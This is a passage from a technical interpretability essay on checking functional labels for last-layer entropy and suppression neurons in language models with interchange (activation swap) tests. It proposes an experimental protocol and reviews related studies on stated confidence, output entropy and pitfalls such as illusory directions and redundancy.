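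For a last-layer neuron, if the experimenter measures $R$ and $a$ directly, the high-level model has only arithmetic left to do. The interchange test can then fail only if the neuron writes outside the null space or at an angle to the rest of the vector, and the mediation test already covers much of this. Testing how the language model uses the neuron requires a high-level model that computes $a$ from the text. For example, it might set $a$ to 10 when the text is repeating an earlier passage and to 2 otherwise. Any source with repetition should then have the same effect on a given base, and a source without repetition should have no effect on a base that also lacks it.

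This version of the test can separate two labels that ablations often fail to distinguish. Suppose the source prompt ends in a famous fact that the model predicts confidently without repetition. If the neuron "lowers confidence on repeated text", copying its activation into an ordinary base prompt should have no effect. If it "lowers confidence wherever the model would be very sure", the swap should raise the base's entropy as much as a repeated source does.

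Under the theory, an activation stands for whatever value the high-level variable has on the same input, so one activation can't stand for two values. If the neuron contributes 10 on both the repeated passage and the famous fact, it can't stand for a variable that records only repetition.

"Carries confidence" is sometimes the right prediction. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, the researchers corrupted a model's answer and then restored the original activations at a single token position. The model's stated confidence recovered almost completely. But the activations at one position include many values, and a neuron contributes only one of them.

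Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, developed a swap test that takes the "carries" reading, in which a label describes the information a neuron carries. In their example, a neuron labeled "years" is tested on the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If its activation is replaced with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. This test suits a neuron that represents which year the text mentions, but a neuron that suppresses years would fail it even with an accurate label, because it isn't supposed to carry a particular year.

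Huang and colleagues also point out that written labels can be vague. For example, "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether question marks count. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better. A high-level model makes a label precise in this way because it must specify an output for every swap.

### A high-level model for a suppression neuron

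Let $D$ be 1 if a year is plausible but doubtful as the next token, and 0 otherwise. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if token $t$ is a year. The label then becomes

$$\ell_t = z_t - s\,D\,Y_t$$

where $z_t$ is the logit without the neuron and $s$ is the strength of the suppression. For example, "The treaty was signed in" could continue with a year or a city, so $D$ is 1. After "The Second World War ended in", a year is very likely and $D$ is 0.

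With the second text as the base and the first as the source, the swap should lower every year's logit by $s$. If years had 95% of the probability and $s$ is 1, their share would fall to 87%. Swapping in the other direction should raise the year logits. If years had 30% of the probability after "The treaty was signed in", their share would rise to 54%. In both directions, the gaps between the other tokens' logits should stay the same. The gaps between different years' logits should stay nearly the same, but not exactly, since a real neuron won't affect every year equally.

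A suppression neuron's effect should remain when the experimenter freezes the divisor, unlike an entropy neuron's. But the divisor still influences the size of the effect, because the normalisation divides the neuron's contribution along with everything else. If one base vector is four times as long as another, the same activation lowers the year logits by a quarter as much. A more exact model would therefore replace $s$ with $s/T$.

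To test this label, the experimenter should measure the logits of years directly, because entropy and probabilities can both mislead. Suppressing years can make the model either more or less certain, so entropy may rise or fall. After "She bought a new pair of", years already have almost no probability, so even a large fall in their logits would barely change their probabilities.

A separate test of whether the word "doubtful" belongs in the label needs sources in which a year is implausible, sources in which it is plausible but doubtful, and sources in which it is nearly certain. Under the high-level model, only the doubtful sources suppress years. If the nearly certain sources suppress years equally, the label should be "suppresses years when a year is plausible". If the implausible sources also do so, the neuron lowers the year logits by about the same amount whatever the context.

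### A proposed protocol

Published work already contains nearly everything needed to test these labels. The protocol proposed here combines those pieces and adds specific input pairs, a way to measure rescaling, and pass marks.

Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of source input largely defines the task. For example, if an experimenter replaces the correct name in a sentence with a random one, the model only has to prefer the correct name to a random name. Their benchmark therefore fixes in advance which source input is paired with each original input.

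For entropy neurons, some pairs of texts should share a top token but differ in confidence. "The capital of France is" and "The city I love most in France is" might both lead to "Paris", but the model would be much more certain in the first case. If the neuron responds to confidence, copying its activation from the first text to the second should raise the second's entropy and keep "Paris" as the top token. Other pairs should have different top tokens but similar confidence, such as texts that lead to the capitals of France and Japan. Swapping the neuron's activation between these texts should change little. If the swap moves probability from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the neuron carries information about the answer.

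The experimenter should check in the unaltered model that each pair has the intended properties. Huang and colleagues similarly require tasks that the model already solves perfectly, so that a failed swap is evidence against the label rather than a sign that the model can't do the task. The experimenter should use the high-level model to determine which pairs are impactful. Keeping only pairs where the neuron's activation differs would discard the cases in which the neuron didn't respond as the label implies.

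Repeated passages provide natural pairs for an interchange test. Stolfo and colleagues came close to a swap when they clipped activations in the second occurrence of a passage to the mean from the first, but they used a single value for all positions. A full interchange test would give each position in the second occurrence the activation from the corresponding token in the first.

An experimenter should swap neurons both singly and together, especially neurons for the same tokens, which may work as an ensemble. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. The six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small have only 64 subsets, so the same analysis would take little compute.

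The effects of entropy neurons shouldn't simply add up. Suppose that two neurons each add a vector of length 10, and that the rest of the vector has length 10 and is at right angles to both. The total length is 22.4 if the neurons write in the same direction, 17.3 if they write at right angles, and 10 if they write in opposite directions. The high-level model for a group therefore has to include the angles between the output vectors.

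Instead of hand-picking a group, the experimenter could rank all the neurons in the layer by $\rho$ and swap progressively more of them. Huang and colleagues used this procedure, but ranked neurons by the confidence an automatic method assigned to their labels.

**Graded measures.** Many swap tests check only the top token. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts a swap as successful if the model predicts the source's token. An entropy neuron should score close to zero on that measure if its label is right. If the test instead requires the base's token to remain the top token, a neuron that does nothing will score 100%.

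A graded measure can compare whole distributions. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) uses a ratio of KL divergences to compare the prediction after a swap with the two original predictions. This ratio is useful for a neuron that carries content. But when the two texts have different top tokens, swapping an entropy neuron's activation should leave the prediction much closer to the base text's than to the other text's, so the entropy label needs a different measure.

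The natural choice is to plot the logits after the swap against the logits before it and fit a straight line. In a model without an offset, the slope gives the rescaling, and the scatter around the line shows the neuron's other effects. In the worked example, the slopes should be 0.72 and 0.97. Rank correlation is a simpler way to check whether the tokens keep their order, but it should cover only the top hundred or so, because a correlation over all 50,257 tokens would mostly reflect ones the model would never choose.

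Measuring small effects also requires precise arithmetic. Multiplying a lead of 4 logits by 0.97 changes it by only about 0.1. When Yavuz used a 16-bit number format to save memory, repeated measurements of the same intervention could differ by 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. An effect of 0.1 is smaller than those differences, so the experimenter should use 32-bit numbers.

**Controls.** Random neurons from the same layer are the usual control, but most of them change the residual vector very little, so they may do nothing simply because their contributions are small. A fairer control is a neuron whose contribution is as long as the entropy neuron's in each text (2 in the base and 10 in the source in the worked example). If it also writes at right angles to the rest of the vector, it will lengthen the vector just as much and rescale the logits by the same factor. The entropy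 neuron should differ from these controls in lacking other effects, so the controls should show much more scatter around the fitted line.

When testing a suppression neuron, a general flattening of the prediction can look like suppression. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which tests neurons that influence a model's default language, handles a similar problem with controls tuned to cause the same change in entropy or the same KL divergence. Here, the control could divide all the logits by a number chosen to produce the same entropy as the swap. The swap should lower the year logits, relative to those of similarly ranked tokens, more than this control does.

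Swaps between inputs with the same high-level value, such as two passages that both repeat earlier text, should do almost nothing. Some swaps must also succeed, or the method may be unable to detect anything. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* checked this by swapping the residual stream at each layer, and at the best layer the models recovered 96–104% of their normal accuracy. For a last-layer neuron, swapping the entire final residual vector should exactly reproduce the model's prediction on the source input, which is a good check on the code.

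Under the theory of approximate abstraction, the experimenter chooses how to compare outputs, which swaps to include, how to combine the results into a score, and what score counts as a pass. These choices can turn a failure into a pass, so the experimenter should write them down before running the test.

A sensible rule for an entropy neuron might require the measured reduction in the logits to differ from the predicted reduction by at most a quarter on at least 90% of pairs. For a predicted reduction of 28%, a measured reduction of 21% to 35% would pass. A fixed tolerance is riskier. If the predicted slope is 0.97 and the tolerance is 0.05, a neuron that does nothing will pass, because its slope is 1. The rule should also set a maximum for the scatter and require the matched controls to fail on most pairs. With 500 pairs, the standard error of a 90% pass rate is about 1.3 percentage points.

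The final test should use new pairs. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026), a method for finding where a network stores high-level variables, uses separate pairs to search for locations, to tune the intervention and to test it. The tuning includes the strength of the swap, but a test of a function label should leave that strength at its natural value. Otherwise the neuron may take an activation that it never has on real text.

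Test plans sometimes have to change. Yavuz first defined an effective subset as one that removed half of the right answer's lead, but none of the 4,096 subsets did, so Yavuz changed the definition for later analyses and reported both the original result and the change. If a swap test of neuron 11.2378 does not support the label "regulates confidence" but the results seem to fit "lowers confidence on repeated text", the narrower label needs its own test on new pairs.

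## What interchange tests have found and what they leave open

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an interchange test of an entropy neuron or a suppression neuron, or any other test that replaces such a neuron's activations with ones resampled from real inputs, though someone may have run one informally. The available evidence from interchange tests comes from related cases.

Stolfo and colleagues came closest to an interchange test on the neurons themselves. On repeated text, they clipped the neurons' activations to their mean from the text's first occurrence. They did not set a neuron to its high, second-occurrence activation on text without repetition.

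*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) comes closer to a swap with entropy as the outcome. The researchers grouped tokens by how much they had surprised the model, then pushed the activations in layers 0 to 39 halfway towards a group's average. Pushing towards high-surprise groups raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards low-surprise groups lowered it. Entropy neurons may help produce this response, but the experiment can't show whether they do, because it steered 40 layers at once and didn't isolate any neurons.

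The closest interchange test of suppression was on attention heads, not neurons. Dahiya and Blondin counted a head as a suppressor only if it reduced support for the repeated name and its effect had the same sign in both directions of an identity swap. Fifteen heads met both criteria in their own 160M model, and 14 did in the released one. Tests of a year neuron should set a similar requirement, because a component that merely disrupts the prediction could pass in one direction by chance.

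*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions, in the Llama and Mistral families, have largely the same entropy neurons with very similar weights. In a future test, an experimenter could therefore run both versions on the same text and copy a neuron's activation from one to the other. This would show how much of any difference in entropy between the two models passes through that neuron.

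### Testing neuron labels by swapping

Huang and colleagues ran the main swap test of neuron labels, using labels that GPT-4 had written for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Before intervening on the model, they checked whether 300 of the highest-scoring labels described when the neurons activated. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of the strings its label covered (a precision of 0.64), and the label covered half of the strings that activated the neuron (a recall of 0.50).

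These labels had all scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in the original project. The score measured how well GPT-4 could predict a neuron's activations from its label, using only ten excerpts: the five with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates on "2000" but not "2001", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label would probably still get a perfect score, because random excerpts rarely contain "2001". One neuron labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" was just as active on words for major changes.

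For the swaps, Huang and colleagues chose six concepts that covered 27% of the labels, and wrote two tasks for each:

| Concept | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Numbers | Converting units; comparing two years |
| Verbs | Choosing a tense; transitive and intransitive verbs |
| Locations | Naming a country's capital; naming a landmark's city |
| People's names | Choosing "he" or "she"; naming a person's office |
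| Time expressions | Choosing a verb's tense; naming the next day |
| Plurals | Subject–verb agreement; noun–pronoun agreement |

Each task had 256 random pairs of inputs, each with a base and a source. A swap succeeded if the model gave the source's answer on the base input. Huang and colleagues swapped between 1% and 100% of the neurons, starting with those whose labels matched the concept best. On most tasks, this worked about as well as choosing neurons at random. Choosing them by labels about numbers worked somewhat better than random. Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs worked far better on every task.

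So the swaps could work, but the labels were a poor guide to which neurons to swap. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best produced 80% of the effect, but that is still hundreds of neurons. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the way the neuron's label implied.

This result applies only partly to suppression and entropy neurons. GPT-4 wrote its labels from the text that activated each neuron, so they describe what the neuron detects, whereas a label like "suppresses years" describes what a neuron does to the output.

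The test was also very hard for a single neuron to pass, because each template had at least 30 possible fillers and the neuron's activation would have needed a different, usable value for each year or city. A label such as "suppresses years when a year is plausible but doubtful" needs only two values, which one neuron can easily represent. But if a researcher writes the "when" part of that label after looking at the neuron's strongest activations, it could easily have a precision of 0.64, as GPT-4's labels did.

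*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) found a similar result in medical question answering. Some neurons' activations helped to detect hallucinated answers, but intervening on those neurons changed correctness no more reliably than intervening on random ones, even at greater strength. How well a neuron detected hallucinations didn't predict its causal effect. So even if an entropy neuron is more active when the model is wrong, researchers would still need to swap or ablate its activation to show that it has an effect.

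Replacing a single neuron's activation can sometimes change a model's answer. Yavuz asked small models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz then replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their activations on the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Across three models, this swap made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while swapping 12 random neurons never did. In eight of the 28 cases, swapping one neuron was enough.

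This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, because Yavuz selected neurons for their effect on the question being tested. On other questions of the same type, the same neurons typically removed only 9–18% of the correct answer's lead. Swapping in activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the lead on the original question, so part of the effect was disruption. Saying that a neuron has a particular function means that it performs that function across inputs, which is a much stronger claim than saying it can change one answer.

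### Swapping the confidence a model states

Swaps have worked well for stated confidence. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, answered trivia questions. The researchers then showed it each question with its answer and asked it to rate that answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

In one interchange test, researchers replaced the residual stream at the line break just after the answer with the one from another question. High ratings fell when the replacement came from a question with a low rating, and low ratings rose when it came from a question with a high rating. The effect peaked at layer 26 of 62. Because any foreign activation may disrupt the model a little, the researchers used swaps between questions with similar ratings as the control. They also matched the questions and answers for length.

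The same swap worked at the colon where the model gives its rating, but only in later layers. It did not work at the token right after the line break, even though a linear probe could decode the rating there. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark where the model nearly always gave high ratings, the upward shift was visible but not statistically significant.

Steering showed a similar pattern. Adding a "high confidence" direction at the line break or at the final colon raised the rating, but adding it at the first token of the answer did not. Adding it at the token just before the answer, where the model predicts how the answer will begin, also had no effect. This last result matters most for entropy neurons, because that token is one of the places where they would affect the answer.

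These experiments replaced or shifted the whole residual stream at one position, a vector of thousands of numbers. They show where the model stores something its rating depends on, but not which neurons write it.

### Stated confidence and output entropy are different quantities

A last-layer neuron can affect later positions only through the tokens the model outputs. So if a last-layer entropy neuron flattens the model's prediction of an answer, it can change the later rating only by changing the answer.

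The neuron could also act when the model gives its rating. But rescaling the logits can't change a greedy rating in Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers also tested, just as it can't change a greedy answer in Llama-3-8B.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* presents its findings as the missing account of the signals that entropy neurons act on. This is doubtful because the signal at the line break forms after the answer, too late to influence an entropy neuron while the model is predicting that answer. The signal and the entropy neuron's activity could still share an earlier cause.

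The link between ratings and output probabilities was also weak. Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the model's ratings of the same questions in another run explained 40%. Activations at the line break explained 38% beyond what the probabilities explained. The summaries leave out entropy, which also depends on the probabilities of alternative tokens, so the correlation with entropy could be somewhat different.

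A model's output probabilities and its stated confidence both seem to affect its behaviour. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Calibrated output probabilities and stated confidence each helped predict when a model would abstain, even after accounting for the other. This was true of stated confidence even though it was worse than the probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

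They also steered Gemma 3 27B towards high confidence, which made it abstain less often, and towards low confidence, which made it abstain more often. However, they built the steering direction by contrasting two sets of questions, one where the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining and one where it barely did. The direction may therefore partly represent the choice to abstain, in which case steering with it would change abstention whether or not it changed confidence.

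A third quantity is the model's internal information about whether it is right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B the probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. The two quantities could still be related. A probe that uses only entry 1 of a vector is at right angles to one that uses only entry 2, but their predictions will agree closely if the entries rise and fall together.

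Their steering results are easier to interpret. On math problems, adding or subtracting a confidence direction moved Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 65% up to 99% or down to 23%. Qwen2.5-7B's changed much less on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from 60% up to 64% or down to 53%.

Output entropy can also be a poor guide to correctness. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that token entropy separated right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Probes of the residual stream reached 0.80 to 0.94 in the same four models. On three standard question sets, the probability that Qwen2-7B assigned to its answer being true did about as well as the internal signal.

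Cho and colleagues also used swaps. They learned a small set of directions that, when exchanged between a correct and an incorrect example, should flip the prediction of correctness. One to five directions worked best in the five models they tested. But they scored the swaps by how well the result predicted correctness, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model's own answer or its entropy would change. "Regulates output entropy" is the safer label for an entropy neuron, because the evidence for the neuron doesn't cover the other two quantities.

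### Success through a normally inactive direction

A swap can succeed without revealing how the model normally works. Makelov and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 against methods that search for a direction to swap. Their point, as Muratore and Mathis (2026) summarise it in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, is that a subspace can change the output through a pathway unrelated to the feature it is named after.

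A small example shows how. Suppose a model has two internal numbers. The first is 1 on the base and −1 on the source, but the output ignores it. The second would change the output, but it is 0 on every real input. Now swap along the diagonal direction $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$(1, 0) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\mathbf{v} = (0, -1)$$

The second number is now −1, a value it never normally has, so the output changes. The diagonal direction therefore appears to carry the feature, although the model uses neither number to process it.

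The null space could supply the first number in this example, since it is large, varies with the input and has almost no direct effect on the logits. A search for the best direction could mix a lot of null space with a little of a direction that directly affects the logits. The swap might then change the answer, and the researcher might conclude that the null space stores answers. Repeating the swap with the final divisor frozen would reveal the mixture, because movement within an exact null space then has no effect. Such movement also has no effect in the models from which Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm.

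In 2024, Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that Makelov and colleagues define an illusion so broadly that even sound explanations can count as one. For a single neuron, a simpler reply is that the swap involves no search for a direction, so it can't mix the neuron with an unused one. The neuron also takes a value that it actually has on the source input.

A related problem remains for entropy neurons, which can pass an interchange test even if other neurons cancel their effect on the model's confidence in normal use. Suppose that the rest of the residual vector has length 10, and that two neurons write in opposite null directions. They contribute 2 and −2 on ordinary text, and 10 and −10 on repeated text. They always cancel, so the length stays at 10. But if an experimenter copies only the first neuron's activation from repeated text to ordinary text, the null component becomes 8, the length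 rises to 12.8, and every logit shrinks by 22%, so the neuron passes the test.

In GPT2-medium, the output vectors of neurons 945 and 2882 point in nearly opposite directions, but nobody seems to have reported whether their activations rise together. Like interchange tests, clipping and mean ablation change one neuron while leaving its partner alone, so they don't show whether the two cancel each other in normal use. An experimenter should therefore record the null component of the whole residual stream in unaltered runs. If it grows on repeated text, the extra activity of neuron 11.2378 isn't simply being cancelled.

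### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that almost any network can pass an interchange test if the function that translates between its activations and the high-level variables is flexible enough. Using such a function, they got even randomly initialised language models to pass. The function itself can perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

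Researchers usually respond to this objection by restricting the alignment, which is why Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps. Even a learned linear map often adds little. On a multiple-choice task in Gemma 2 2B, Chang and colleagues swapped directions found by principal component analysis, a standard method that ignores the task. Swapping these directions gave accuracy within 3.5 percentage points of the best learned rotation.

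A test of one fixed neuron has no alignment to learn, so this objection doesn't apply directly. But researchers can still have flexibility in choosing the neuron. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in its last layer. Suppose they are all useless and each has a 50% chance of passing on any given pair. Over 100 pairs, the best of them would still pass about 67, and a researcher who reported only that neuron would seem to have found a real effect. Its score would fall back to about 50 on 100 new pairs.

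The choice of measure can also determine the result. Muratore and Mathis list the possible answers in advance, then measure the total probability the model gives to the list and how that probability is divided among the answers. If the list contains every year, a neuron that suppresses years should change the total but leave the division nearly the same. Most of their experiments score only the division, which suits a variable that selects an answer, but a perfect suppression neuron would score as if it did nothing.

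### Unnatural states

Grant and colleagues showed in 2025 that common interventions often push a model's internal states outside their usual range. They distinguished harmless departures, such as those in directions that the next weights map to zero, from departures that activate otherwise inactive pathways.

An unusual component in the unembedding's null space can change the whole prediction through the final normalisation, even though it has no direct effect on the logits. Since no layers follow a last-layer neuron, the main risk is that a swap gives the residual vector an unnatural length. An experimenter can check for this by comparing the vector's length after each swap with the range on real text.

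The researchers who studied stated confidence ran a check of this kind. They report that their interventions stayed within the natural variation between questions, but their figures don't fully support this. At the line break in layer 25, 90% of natural pairs had a cosine similarity of 0.998 to 1.000. Steering at the lower strength gave 0.999, within that range, but steering at the higher strength gave 0.992 to 0.994, clearly below it.

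Their control position, the next token, is more reassuring. The same interventions moved the residual stream about as far there but had no effect on the rating, so a general disturbance can't easily explain the results. Cosine similarity also can't reveal much about small but important differences if nearly all natural states have a similarity above 0.998.

### Redundancy

A failed swap doesn't prove that a component has no role, because other components may carry the same information. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers, replacing the activations at the line break with an average didn't disrupt the stated confidence, but swapping in activations from a high-confidence question raised it. The researchers suggest that the text of the reasoning also carries the information, so the model doesn't need the activations at the line break but still responds to them.

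Yavuz's results show redundancy among neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases where the 12 neurons changed the preferred answer, two groups with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer's original lead was below 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was larger. The contrast is plausible, because a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn, but it needs confirming because Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the results.

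In the last layer, only the normalisation can produce self-repair, so the other neurons there don't respond to a swap. If ten neurons each lower the year logits by 0.1, swapping one will change those logits by about 0.1. Measuring the logits would detect this change, but checking only the top token would probably miss it. Redundancy is therefore a serious objection to a null result if the test only checked whether the answer changed, but a much weaker one if it measured the logits precisely.
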